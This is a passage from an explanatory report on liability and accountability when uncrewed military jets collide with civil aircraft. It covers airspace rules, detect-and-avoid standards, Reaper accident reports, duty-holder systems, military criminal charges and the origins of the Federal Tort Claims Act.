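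- clear weather, with the commander or an observer continuously watching the surrounding airspace by eye
- continuous surveillance by a ground station or another aircraft that is in contact with the commander
- an onboard system, certified by the armed service, that is "sufficient to provide separation" from other aircraft.

Observers on the ground cannot see the airspace around a distant jet. If the link to the aircraft is lost, surveillance from elsewhere is little use, and the onboard system is the only one of these protections that can still move the aircraft out of the way. The instruction gives no figure for "sufficient" and leaves the judgement to the service that wants to fly the aircraft. Commanders may suspend these procedures in war or an emergency, but must still minimise the danger to non-hostile traffic.

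| Rule | Does it bind a US military aircraft? |
|---|---|
| Article 3(d) of the Chicago Convention | It binds the US government when it regulates the aircraft |
| ICAO flight procedures | Not as international law; the Defense Department requires them in international airspace when practical |
| The Defense Department's instruction | Yes, in international airspace, as an internal military rule |
| FAA air traffic rules | Generally yes in US airspace, with exemptions |
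| Civil pilot licences and airworthiness certificates | No; the armed service gives its own approvals |
| ICAO's standards for remotely piloted aircraft | No |

The standards for remotely piloted aircraft are new. ICAO announced in April 2024 that operators would need a special certificate, as well as a licence for the remote pilot and a certificate of airworthiness for the aircraft. The operating rules apply from 26 November 2026, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. They cover international flights in controlled airspace and at controlled aerodromes, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV*. They don't apply to domestic flights or in uncontrolled airspace, where many light aeroplanes fly, and under the Chicago Convention they don't bind military aircraft anywhere.

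An armed force could still adopt these standards by choice, and a victim's lawyer could cite them as evidence of what careful operators do. They would fit a Reaper better than a collaborative combat aircraft, because they assume a licensed pilot is flying the aircraft.

### Closed airspace and permission to leave it

The simplest way to prevent a collision is to keep civil traffic out of the airspace the military aircraft is using. According to ICAO guidance on civil and military cooperation, civil and military aircraft usually can't use the same block of airspace at once, so states set boundaries between them. Flying an uncrewed aircraft with poor sensors may be careful enough inside a closed area, since no civil traffic should be there. It may not be if the aircraft strays out or its lost-link route crosses the boundary.

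An armed force generally needs the FAA's permission to fly an uncrewed aircraft outside closed airspace in the United States. This permission is often a certificate of waiver or authorization, which can limit the flight's route, height and time. The certificate can also require a substitute for a pilot's eyes, such as observers on the ground, a crewed aeroplane flying alongside or a ground radar.

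Investigators can check whether the flight kept to these conditions and whether the permission reflected what the applicant knew. In the sample case, a valid certificate would be weak evidence of care if the armed force had asked to rely on the jet's sensor among light aeroplanes without mentioning the supplier's warning about small aircraft.

The FAA is also preparing a rule for civil drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, with a legal deadline of 7 December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the proposal would require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to these drones. Aircraft near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas would be exempt. A government might cite this civil rule after a military collision to argue that the other pilot should have been broadcasting.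 That argument would be unconvincing if the pilot had no duty to broadcast or to give way to the military aircraft.

### See-and-avoid and its limits

In civil airspace, the last protection against a collision is the pilot's eyesight. When the weather allows, pilots must watch for other aircraft and avoid them, even when flying on instruments under a controller's direction. The FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), which is advice rather than regulation, explains why human vision is poorly suited to this task. The eye can identify an object only within a cone of about 10 to 15 degrees, and it takes one or two seconds to refocus from the instrument panel to a distant aircraft. An aircraft on a collision course also appears almost motionless, and for a long time it hardly seems to grow before it suddenly fills the window.

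A collision over Moncks Corner, South Carolina, on 7 July 2015 shows these limits. Both aircraft had pilots on board, so the case is evidence about human lookout, not software. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, an Air Force F-16 was flying a practice instrument approach to Charleston under radar direction and had descended to about 1,600 feet when a Cessna 150 took off from a nearby airport. The Cessna's pilot was not in radio contact with the Charleston controller.

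About 30 seconds before the collision, the controller told the F-16 pilot about traffic two miles ahead. Ten seconds later, she told the pilot to turn left if the traffic was not in sight. The pilot asked her to confirm the distance, and she then ordered an immediate turn. The F-16 was still turning when it hit the Cessna. Both people in the Cessna were killed, and the F-16 pilot ejected.

The fighter pilot never saw the Cessna, according to FLYING Magazine's *U.S. Government Accepts Responsibility for July 2015 Midair*. An animation of the radar data suggested that the F-16 would most likely have passed behind the Cessna if the controller had done nothing. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that each pilot's view of the other aircraft was obstructed.

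The civilian and military inquiries described the cause differently. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the controller's failure to resolve the conflict properly. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, she had assumed that the Cessna would stay close to its airport. Air Combat Command's *F-16 Midair Collision Accident Investigation Released* (2016) listed both pilots' inability to see and avoid each other first and the controller's direction second. That inability was not necessarily a fault; Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Releases Its Investigation Into F-16 Cessna Collision* says that the F-16 pilot had an obstructed view and too little time to avoid the collision.

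In August 2015 a business jet flying for the US Navy collided with a Cessna 172 near San Diego, killing all five people on the two aircraft. The NTSB again blamed a controller's error, and AOPA reports that the pilots in both collisions had little chance of seeing the oncoming traffic. These cases make it hard to defend a flight plan that relies on the other pilot to spot a fast military jet, or to blame a light aeroplane's pilot merely for failing to see one.

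### Twelve seconds for the supervisor

The FAA guidance estimates that a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to react to another aircraft before their own begins to change course. The estimate comes from figures that the US Naval Aviation Safety Center released and a Canadian accident report quoted.

| Step | Seconds | Would a clear alert save this time? |
|---|---|---|
| See an object | 0.1 | Yes |
| Recognise it as an aircraft | 1.0 | Yes |
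| Realise that it is on a collision course | 5.0 | Yes |
| Decide which way to turn | 4.0 | Only if the alert also recommends a manoeuvre |
| Move the controls | 0.4 | No |
| Wait for the aircraft to respond | 2.0 | No |

In the sample case, the link returned 12 seconds before impact. A supervisor who needed the full 12.5 seconds would have been half a second too late even if the link had no delay.

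A satellite link adds more time. Satellites that stay above one point on the equator orbit at about 36,000 km, so a signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to travel up to one and back down. The jet's data makes that trip to reach the supervisor, and the order makes it in the other direction. Together the two trips add about 0.5 seconds, not counting the time equipment takes to process the signals, and bring the total to 13 seconds. The aircraft would have collided a second before the jet started to turn.

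The result changes if the supervisor learned from the alert at once that an aeroplane was dead ahead on a collision course. The supervisor could then skip the first three steps, which take 6.1 seconds, and the remaining steps would take 6.4 seconds. With an assumed total link delay of 1.5 seconds, the jet would start to respond after 7.9 seconds, with 4.1 seconds to spare. If it pulled up with an extra 1 g, an upward acceleration equal to gravity, it would climb about 270 feet in that time, probably enough to miss.

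So investigators can't clear the supervisor on the arithmetic alone. If the alert was only a flashing light, or if the supervisor could only send broad orders such as "return to base", nobody could reasonably have expected the supervisor to prevent the collision. If the console showed the aeroplane's position and had a button for an emergency climb, investigators should ask why the supervisor did not press it. The FAA's figures are for a pilot looking out of a window, and a supervisor who has just regained the link may need longer to understand the situation. The best evidence would come from putting other trained supervisors at the same console, giving them the same alert unexpectedly, and timing their responses.

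### Detect and avoid in numbers

The software had far more time than the supervisor. To judge how it used that time, investigators can borrow a civil standard from RTCA, a US body that writes technical standards for aviation electronics. Its DO-365 standard for larger uncrewed aircraft turns the old instruction to stay "well clear" of other traffic into measurements. Away from airports, an uncrewed aircraft loses well clear when all of the following are true at once:

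- the adjusted time to closest approach is 35 seconds or less
- the two aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally
- their heights differ by 450 feet or less.

The adjusted time is (r² − D²) ÷ (r × v), where r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, v is the speed at which they are closing and D is 4,000 feet. Simply dividing distance by closing speed would give a misleadingly long time when one aircraft drifts slowly towards another that is already close. The adjusted time falls to zero once the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart.

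Engineers also use a much smaller volume to define a near mid-air collision, which occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Most of these encounters do not end in contact, but at that distance the aircraft miss each other largely by luck.

In the sample case the aircraft closed at 520 knots, or about 878 feet per second. The jet lost well clear when the adjusted time fell to 35 seconds, with the aircraft about 31,200 feet (5.1 nautical miles) apart and roughly 36 seconds from impact. The radar had detected the aeroplane at 8 nautical miles, 55 seconds before impact. The software therefore had nearly 20 seconds to begin a manoeuvre before the jet lost well clear, and another 35 seconds before the jet entered the near-collision volume. The supervisor's alert arrived about 24 seconds after the jet lost well clear. At the correct height,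 1,000 feet above the aeroplane, the jet would never have lost well clear.

DO-365 does not bind military aircraft, so breaching its thresholds does not automatically make a military flight unlawful. Crews flying under due regard may use "well clear" to mean a much smaller separation than DO-365 does. *Due Regard*, a guide to such operations, warns that a separation of 500 feet will probably set off collision alerts in civil aircraft. Investigators who read in a military report that an aircraft remained "well clear" should find out what distance the writer meant.

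### Why a good average does not prove care

Engineers often summarise the performance of a detect-and-avoid system as a risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. They usually estimate it by simulating many encounters twice, once with the system and once without. A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio of 0.1 means it reduces near collisions by 90 per cent.

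Suppose engineers simulate 10,000 encounters between a military jet and other aircraft, with these invented results:

| Other aircraft | Encounters | Near collisions without the system | Near collisions with the system | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting their position | 9,000 | 360 | 14 | 0.04 |
| Not broadcasting | 1,000 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 40 | 0.10 |

The supplier could truthfully advertise an average risk ratio of 0.10. But the system prevents only 14 in 40 near collisions with light aeroplanes that aren't broadcasting, which is a risk ratio of 0.65. A commander who sends the jet through an area full of such aeroplanes should use the 0.65 figure. Any commander who knows only the average should ask for the breakdown.

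The average can also hide harm that the system causes. Some of the 40 remaining near collisions may have happened only because the software turned one aircraft into the other's path. An overall ratio of 0.10 is still a large improvement, but it would not excuse a manoeuvre that created the danger in a particular encounter.

The ratio also doesn't measure how much danger a commander chose to accept. In this example, an encounter has a 4 per cent chance of becoming a near collision without the system and a 0.4 per cent chance with it. A jet with the system can expect 0.08 near collisions over 20 encounters on a busy route. A jet without it can expect half as many, 0.04, if it has only one encounter in a quiet area. Choosing a quieter route may therefore reduce the risk more than using a better sensor.

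Simulations also depend on what their designers include. If every simulated jet flies at its planned height with a working link, the results are of little use for judging the risk from a jet with a lost link and a mistyped height. But one collision does not prove that a system was badly designed, because even this system leaves 40 near collisions in 10,000 encounters. To judge a particular flight, investigators need to know how the system performed against that kind of aircraft in those conditions, and who knew about any weakness beforehand.

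### A careful pilot or a well-designed system

It is not settled whether a court should compare avoidance software with a careful human pilot or with a well-designed system. The human comparison is easy to understand, and a judge can apply it without first learning how a radar tracker works. People in a light aeroplane also arguably deserve the same protection whether or not the oncoming jet has a pilot, and the armed force chose to remove the pilot.

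The standard of a careful pilot can be very low. Two pilots failed to see each other at Moncks Corner, and the inquiries did not treat either as having had a good chance of seeing the other. If software had a radar that could detect a small aeroplane at 8 miles, it would make little sense to excuse the software for missing one because a human would have missed it too. The standard can also be too demanding. A pilot might recognise from an aeroplane's behaviour that it is about to join a landing pattern, but software that could not do this might still cause far fewer collisions overall.

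Comparing the software with a well-designed system means asking what competent engineers could have built with the technology, money and knowledge they had. This test covers the whole system, including the choice of sensor, the alerts, the lost-link plan and the limits on where the aircraft may fly. It also allows for trade-offs, since engineers have good reason to discard some tracks. A program that treated every faint radar return as an aeroplane would swerve to avoid birds and rain, perhaps into somebody else's path.

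However, this test makes victims depend even more on the supplier's records and on expert witnesses. It can also turn back into a comparison of averages if the supplier argues that the rule for discarding tracks prevented more accidents than it caused. Even if true, that may not answer a family who can show that a slightly different rule would have saved their relatives and kept the same benefit.

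It is better to use both comparisons, each for a different purpose. The conduct of a careful pilot should set the minimum. If the software did something that would be plainly careless in a person, the armed force or supplier should have to explain why it was acceptable. The design test should then determine whether the people who built and approved the system ought to have made it perform better than a human pilot could.

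In the sample case, a pilot who saw an aeroplane ahead and then ignored it for most of a minute would clearly have been careless, so the software fails the human comparison. Under the design test, the result depends on why the software discarded the track. If engineers had set it to ignore everything slower than 130 knots to filter out birds, it would also have ignored many light aeroplanes, including this one at 120 knots, and that choice would be very hard to defend. If the software discarded the track because of a rare kind of radar interference that thorough testing had not revealed, the engineers would have a much stronger defence. Either way, the commander would have to explain why they accepted the known risk.

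### Broadcasting position after the Washington collision

An aircraft that broadcasts its position is easier for software and people to avoid. ADS-B Out sends the position, and ADS-B In receives other aircraft's broadcasts and can show them to a pilot. According to the FAA guidance, the NTSB found that ADS-B In traffic alerts would have given more than 20 seconds' warning in most of the recent mid-air collisions it studied, which is longer than the 12.5 seconds a pilot needs.

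US rules require ADS-B Out mainly at high altitude and around busy airports, and they allow some military flights to switch it off. No general rule requires ADS-B In, although the NTSB has recommended it since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). In the sample case, the light aeroplane might lawfully not have been broadcasting. If it had been broadcasting and the jet had a receiver, the software would have had a second source of information after it discarded the radar track.

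The Washington collision prompted two competing bills in Congress. The Senate bill, the ROTOR Act, would require ADS-B In much more widely and repeal some of the military's exemptions. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025, and the Pentagon endorsed it afterwards. The day before the House voted, the Pentagon withdrew its support, citing costs and "operational security risks" (FOX 5 DC, *What is the ROTOR Act?*). On 24 February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds needed under a fast-track procedure (Roll Call, *Senate aviation safety bill rejected by House*, 2026).

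The security objection has some merit for ADS-B Out, because anyone with a suitable receiver can follow the broadcasts. It is much weaker for a routine training flight near a civilian airport, and the bill's sponsors said the bill kept exceptions for certain classified flights. The objection hardly applies to ADS-B In, which lets an aircraft receive the positions of others without revealing its own, though fitting it to a large fleet would cost money.

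The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10 in April 2026. It would require military aircraft to have collision-prevention technology by 2031, with exceptions for fighters, bombers, drones and other special mission aircraft, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. Collaborative combat aircraft are drones that do some of the work of fighters, so they would probably be exempt. That is a serious omission, because an aircraft with nobody on board to look out needs to know the positions of other traffic more than a crewed one does.

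On 17 November 2026, congressional negotiators announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out. Senator Maria Cantwell, a sponsor of the ROTOR Act, said there was no deal on the military provisions, according to AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*. She argued that military aircraft sharing civil airspace "must meet the same standards as everyone else", Funk (2026) reports in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*.

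Her co-sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, hoped to pass the bill by the end of the year. Senator Jerry Moran, who chairs the Senate's aviation subcommittee, said two days after the announcement that he would not be surprised if it failed to pass in 2026 (Daleo, 2026, *Congress’ ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*). In early December the military provisions were still unfinished, and the Army had postponed resuming helicopter training near the Washington airport, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. Until Congress passes a new law, a military aircraft with a valid exemption can fly through shared airspace without broadcasting its position, and a court would have to decide whether doing so on a particular flight was reasonable.

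## Responsibility inside the armed force

An armed force can hold its own people to account without waiting for a court, for example by grounding a supervisor on the day of a collision or removing a commander. To do this fairly, it has to know who was responsible for each decision, and the best evidence of that is a record made before takeoff.

Before a flight, someone has to certify that the aircraft is airworthy, accept the remaining risks and approve the mission file, and several people usually share these jobs. During the flight, the supervisor can normally order the aircraft home, and on a test range a safety officer may be able to end the flight by a separate radio command. If the link is lost, the supervisor can no longer stop the flight. The planner and the approving officer have already set its limits, so their work matters more than it would for an aircraft with a pilot on board.

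### The Nimrod Review and the UK's duty holders

The British armed forces assign much of this responsibility to named officers called aviation duty holders. This system followed the loss of a crewed Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 service personnel on board died. The government had a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, review the causes. According to Irwin Mitchell's *New air safety body to be launched* (2009), he found that the accident was preventable and called an earlier safety review of the fleet a "lamentable job" that missed serious design flaws. He criticised the Ministry of Defence and two companies, BAE Systems and QinetiQ.

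Haddon-Cave later told an oil and gas conference that the ministry's rules and organisation had become so complex that it was "difficult to divine who was responsible or accountable for what" (Judiciary of England and Wales, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*). The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including the duty holder structure (Haddon-Cave, *Nimrod Review*, 2009). It also set up a military aviation authority and reviewed its relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009).

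The current rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *RA 1020*, which sets out three levels of duty holder.

| Level | Who holds it | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | The head of the Navy, Army or Air Force | Providing a working safety system and trained, equipped people |
| Operating | A two-star officer | Safe operation and maintenance, and the safety case for each aircraft type |
| Delivery | Usually the commander of an air station | Safe operation and maintenance in a smaller area |

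A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that an aircraft is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The head of the service appoints the people at the two lower levels by name, and each must formally accept the job.

Duty holders must keep the risk to life tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, the second condition means taking every precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If duty holders can't show that they meet both conditions, they should stop routine flying. They also owe a personal duty of care to members of the public their operations may affect, including people in a light aeroplane or a house.

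Duty holders answer to the defence secretary through a chain that runs alongside the ordinary chain of command. A commander can tell them which missions are needed but must not try to influence their safety decisions. If budget planners overrule a duty holder's objection, a named person of at least two-star rank must take responsibility for that decision. The duty holder can still refuse to accept the risk.

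In urgent military circumstances, an operational commander can send an aircraft beyond the limits set by a duty holder. The commander then takes responsibility for the extra risk and must be ready to justify it, afterwards if necessary. Under the regulation, 72 hours is the longest reasonable period for this, except in very unusual cases. After a collision, investigators would want to know whether the flight was within the duty holder's limits, because that largely determines which of the two officers has to explain it.

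The UK applies the same general system to remotely piloted aircraft, with stricter rules for those that pose more danger to other people. Its regulations divide these aircraft into open, specific and certified categories, and the rules for the certified category resemble those for crewed aircraft. For some remotely piloted aircraft and some test flying, the regulator can agree to a duty holder below the rank of station commander. The Ministry of Defence (2024) also lists two separate roles, a sponsor of drone trials and an accountable manager at contractors that fly basic drones.

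RA 1020 describes duty holders as legally accountable, but it does not create a criminal offence. Any prosecution would have to rely on other law, such as the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Crown immunity protects the ministry, but not individual officers, from prosecution under that act.

Naming a responsible officer doesn't ensure that the officer understands the aircraft. The UK already had duty holders when the former head of the Defence Safety Authority criticised the Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer for their poor understanding of the Watchkeeper. A duty holder for a jet with frequently updated software would depend heavily on engineers to explain what each update had changed. The ministry's *RA 1032* does require duty holders' suppliers to support them actively.

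### How the United States divides the same decisions

The US Air Force separates approval of the aircraft from approval of its missions. An engineering authority outside the programme office assesses whether a design is airworthy. For a design still in development, it can issue a temporary flight release that covers a particular configuration within stated limits. If engineers load new mission software, someone has to decide before the next flight whether the existing release still covers the aircraft.

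Before a test flight, reviewers from outside the test team look for hazards, and a riskier test needs approval from a more senior commander. When a contractor flies the aircraft, a government flight representative normally has to approve the operation too, as happened before the Global Hawk crash of 2017. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the YFQ-42A went through safety reviews after its crash before it flew again. The public accounts don't identify the official who accepted the remaining risk.

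The Defense Department assesses design hazards under a standard called MIL-STD-882E, which combines the severity of a possible accident with its likelihood. A hazard that could kill someone is "catastrophic". If such an accident is likely at some point in an aircraft's life, the risk is "high", and only the service's top acquisition official can accept it. If the accident is unlikely but possible, the risk is "serious", and the head of a group of programmes can accept it. A programme manager can accept the risk only if the accident is so improbable that it may never happen.

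A programme office has an incentive to describe a hazard as unlikely, because accepting the risk then requires a less senior official's signature. A risk that seems small for one aircraft can also be alarming across a fleet. If each jet independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal collision during its life, a fleet of 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

A wing or squadron commander then decides whether a particular mission is worth its risks, and can add restrictions such as avoiding light aircraft. That commander generally has no authority to accept a design risk reserved for a senior acquisition official. The British system makes it easier to identify one officer who was responsible for all of the risk. The American system involves more specialists, but after a collision the acquisition official can argue that the unit should have restricted the flight, while the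 unit can respond that it received an approved aircraft.

### What the Reaper accident boards blamed

Published accident reports on the MQ-9 Reaper show how the US Air Force explains crashes. The Reaper is more directly controlled than the new jets, so these cases are only a partial guide. They are also a small selection, because the service averaged 7.2 serious Reaper accidents a year between 2015 and 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025).

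In June 2020 a Reaper crashed just after take-off at Syracuse, New York. The accident board found that the pilot had mixed up two levers, cutting off the engine's fuel when he meant to reduce power. The U.S. Air Force reported that a contractor's operator had also shut down a Reaper's engine in the Seychelles eight years earlier by moving the condition lever, which controls fuel. Pilots of crewed aircraft make this kind of mistake too. In October 2025 a student flying a Skyraider II reached for the wrong fuel control and had to crash-land, according to *Pilot shut off fuel supply, leading to October 2025 Skyraider II crash* (Scanlon, 2026).

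Blaming the Syracuse pilot is accurate but incomplete. The engine would have kept running if he had moved the other lever, but a second engine shutdown involving the same lever is a good reason to examine the design and the training too. People in a different office from the pilot can relocate the lever or fit a guard to it.

A crash at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on 22 August 2023 is more relevant to the problems of partly autonomous aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash describes a normal manual touchdown, after which the pilot moved the throttle to idle. Three seconds after touchdown, the ground station lost its uplink. As designed, the software applied full power and took the aircraft back into the air, but the pilot's throttle lever stayed at idle.

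Six seconds after lift-off, the link returned and control automatically went back to the pilot. His throttle lever was at idle, so the engine dropped to idle and the aircraft stalled. He took another 11 seconds to push the throttle forward, and he made the stall worse by pulling the nose up too steeply. The aircraft hit the runway four seconds later, but nobody was hurt.

The board named two causes, the lost uplink and the crew's failure to carry out and check the go-around procedure. Crews were supposed to match the software's throttle setting or switch off the ground transmitter, so that a returning link wouldn't restore the old command. This crew had faced link problems every day and covered the emergency in its briefing, so the finding against it was reasonable. The board did not list the automatic return to idle throttle as a cause or a contributing factor, although designers could have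 kept the aircraft climbing until the pilot confirmed he was ready to take over. The pilot was also acting as his own operations supervisor because the unit was short of staff, but the board found no evidence that this contributed.

Another Reaper crashed during take-off in Africa in February 2024, around the change from automatic take-off to manual control. The U.S. Air Force again blamed the pilot in *Pilot error leads to MQ-9A crash*. Two cases are too few to show how often such handovers go wrong, but both suggest investigators should examine the handover's design as well as the pilot's reaction.

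Boards tend to name equipment as the cause when the crew followed the checklist and couldn't have saved the aircraft. In 2013 a Reaper fell into Lake Ontario after its navigation systems failed and passed invalid data to the autopilot, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *System malfunctions led to Reaper crash*. The Air Force lost another in the Mediterranean in December 2024 when its propeller separated from its engine. Task & Purpose's *Details in an Air Force crash report open window on drone flights* (2025) says investigators found no error or negligence by the crew, the maintainers or their leaders. The most likely cause was a ring with a history of rapid wear, but the Air Force never recovered the wreckage and couldn't confirm it.

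An investigation that attributes an accident to equipment can leave an organisational decision unexamined. In August 2025 a Reaper's engine failed 19 hours into its first flight after an engine change. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the loss, which the board president signed in August 2026, named one cause, a chafed wire inside the fuel control unit. The manufacturer already knew of similar chafing in other units, but the standard inspection didn't involve removing the unit's top cover. The Reaper, unlike most military aircraft, also doesn't need a check flight after an engine change.

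The lack of a check flight may not have mattered, because this engine had run normally for more than 18 hours and a short test would probably have missed the fault. The limited inspection is more likely to have mattered. The report listed inadequate policy or guidance as a relevant human factor, but the board president did not name it as a cause.

Boards sometimes list the organisation's failings first. In September 2023 a spinning Reaper propeller killed a contractor's test engineer at an airfield in California. The U.S. Air Force report attributed her death to incorrect training on how to take readings near a running engine and to her loss of awareness of her surroundings. It named poor communication and rushed tests as contributing factors. Air Force Materiel Command publicly acknowledged these failings. Boards have also identified people who were not at the controls. The U.S. Air Force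 listed a maintainer's failure to follow instructions as a contributing factor in a 2020 crash in Afghanistan, and cited a late software upload at an emergency ground station after another Reaper lost electrical power.

These reports suggest that boards look first for a failed part or a broken procedure, because they can prove either from a flight log or a checklist. It is harder to prove that a different staffing level, lever or inspection rule would have prevented a particular crash. When a board blames the crew, a reader should therefore check whether other crews had made the same mistake and whether a practical change to the system would have prevented it.

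### Retraining, reprimands and criminal charges

Most errors that lead to discipline do not lead to a trial. A unit can retrain a supervisor, withdraw their qualification or remove them from flying duties. Commanders can issue a written reprimand, which may damage a career, or impose limited punishments such as loss of pay without a full court martial. A senior officer who has lost confidence in a commander can also remove them without proving a crime.

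Accident findings don't settle these decisions. The recent Reaper boards only had to find that a cause was more likely than not, while the 2012 and 2013 boards applied the stricter test of clear and convincing evidence. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and prosecutors can't use the privileged statements or the investigator's opinion to provide it.

Several charges under US military law could apply to a fatal collision. Each requires proof of the accused's conduct, and the two homicide charges also require proof that this conduct caused the death.

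| Charge | Mental state required |
|---|---|
| Dereliction of duty | The accused knew, or should have known, of the duty and failed in it deliberately, carelessly or through inexcusable inefficiency |
| Improper hazarding of an aircraft | Deliberate wrongdoing or ordinary negligence |
| Negligent homicide | Ordinary negligence |
| Involuntary manslaughter by negligence | Culpable negligence: carelessness with a blameworthy disregard for foreseeable consequences to others |

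Ordinary negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonably careful person would have taken in the same circumstances. Where a homicide charge requires only ordinary negligence, a supervisor can be guilty without having been reckless. British service law also makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently, but the usual manslaughter charge for a careless death in England and Wales requires gross negligence and a serious and obvious risk of death.

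Even so, an ordinary mistake is often not an offence. A careful supervisor can misread a confusing display, or choose the worse of two manoeuvres with only a few seconds to think. US military law also distinguishes dereliction from ineptitude, so somebody who honestly tries to do a job but lacks the ability may not be guilty. If that person was untrained, the officer who assigned them to the console may be more accountable.

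An unforeseeable software fault makes a conviction harder still. A supervisor who relied on the software was not careless if competent testing had found no sign of the fault. This defence is weaker if similar faults had appeared before or a supplier had warned about them, because people can take precautions against a known type of failure without knowing exactly when it will occur. Military courts also have to establish what each person knew, and may acquit even when many people have died, as one did after the 1998 Cavalese cable-car disaster.

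Some of the people involved may be outside military discipline. According to the U.S. Air Force report on the August 2025 loss, the company Amentum supplies pilots and sensor operators for some Reaper take-offs and landings. U.S. military law generally doesn't cover civilian contractors in peacetime. Their employer can dismiss them and the government can withdraw their permission to fly, but criminal charges would normally have to be brought under civilian law in a civilian court.

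### A subordinate's crime and a commander's own decision

"Command responsibility" is a specific rule in international criminal law. A commander can be guilty when subordinates under their effective control commit international crimes, the commander knew or should have known, and the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Treaties and courts phrase the knowledge test differently, but the rule always requires a crime by a subordinate.

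A commander can share responsibility for a subordinate's war crime, but an accidental collision rarely involves one. A planner who makes an honest typing error hasn't committed a war crime. Software can't commit one either, because it isn't a person with a criminal state of mind.

A commander who accepts a technical risk is responsible for that decision. Investigators would ask what the commander knew, whether they had authority to accept the risk, what precautions were available and whether the flight justified the risk. A commander could be derelict in duty even if every subordinate behaved perfectly. By military custom, commanders also answer for whatever happens in their units, so an officer may lose a command without having been careless.

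### The planner, the commander and the supervisor

In the sample case, the planner entered the jet's return route 1,000 feet too low. A single typing error would most likely lead to retraining or a reprimand, particularly if the planning software accepted the figure without a warning. The case against the planner would be stronger if unit rules required a second person to check every lost-link height and the planner did not get that check. An officer who signed the mission file without reading it could be as responsible as the planner, since the officer was supposed to catch such errors before signing.

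The commander is in a harder position, because the supplier had warned of exactly this danger. Under the American standard, an accident that could kill two people is catastrophic. If such an accident was unlikely but possible, the decision to accept the design risk would have belonged to the head of a group of programmes. A squadron commander who accepted the risk alone would have exceeded their authority, however carefully they weighed the decision.

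Even if a more senior official had accepted the design risk, the commander still had to make this flight reasonably safe. Flying only in closed airspace, or checking for light aircraft along the return route, would have taken little effort. A British duty holder who rejected such easy precautions would struggle to show that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable. Ignoring the warning could support a charge of dereliction, and perhaps of involuntary manslaughter if the evidence showed a blameworthy disregard for the danger. The commander would have a much better defence if they had ordered a safe route and the planner had mistakenly put the jet on a different one. But the planner's error doesn't explain why the jet failed to avoid the aeroplane, so the planner and the commander may share responsibility.

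Whether the supervisor deserves any punishment for the last 12 seconds depends on the alert and the console. Investigators should also look at the period before that. If procedures required the supervisor to call air traffic control immediately when the link failed, and the supervisor didn't, that omission could be careless even if the reaction in the last 12 seconds was not.

### One person supervising several aircraft

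Suppose the supervisor is responsible for four jets, each of which needs attention 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. When one jet sends an alert, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one of the other three also needs attention. With eight jets, the chance rises to 30 per cent.

Real emergencies may cluster more than this. Jamming or a satellite failure could cut all four links at once, and all four alerts could arrive when the links return. In the earlier calculation, a supervisor with a clear alert could get the jet to respond after 7.9 seconds, including 4.4 seconds to choose a manoeuvre and move the controls. If the supervisor first spent 4.4 seconds on another jet, this one would start to respond after 12.3 seconds, just too late to avoid the collision.

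If a supervisor handled two simultaneous alerts as quickly as anyone could, responsibility would shift towards whoever decided that one person could oversee four jets, and towards the engineers who designed the display. Investigators would need evidence from trials in which several jets failed at once, because trials with only one failure would not test the dangerous case. They would also need to know whether the supervisor could refuse another aircraft when already busy. If regulations allowed refusal but commanders punished people for it, the regulations would be weak evidence that the supervisor had real control.

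Broad orders to a group of aircraft complicate the record further. If a fighter pilot tells four jets to search an area and their software divides it between them, the pilot has chosen the area but not the path of the jet that hits a civilian aeroplane. The pilot can still be responsible for sending the group into busy airspace. The person who approved the software for group flights should have to explain how it allocates paths and what it does when a jet loses its link.

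## Compensation from the state

Victims' families usually seek money from the state, since disciplining a planner or a commander does not compensate them. The state employs most of the people involved and can afford the damages. Whether the families succeed depends heavily on which mistake they can prove and where the aircraft came down.

### Sovereign immunity and the Federal Tort Claims Act

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent. *Federal Tort Claims Act* explains that before 1946, almost everyone harmed by a US federal employee had to persuade Congress to pass a private bill, a law that paid a particular claimant. In July 1945 an Army B-25 bomber flew into the Empire State Building in fog, killing its three occupants and 11 people in the building. Congress passed the Federal Tort Claims Act the following year and extended it to claims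 from January 1945 onwards, so it covered claims from the crash.

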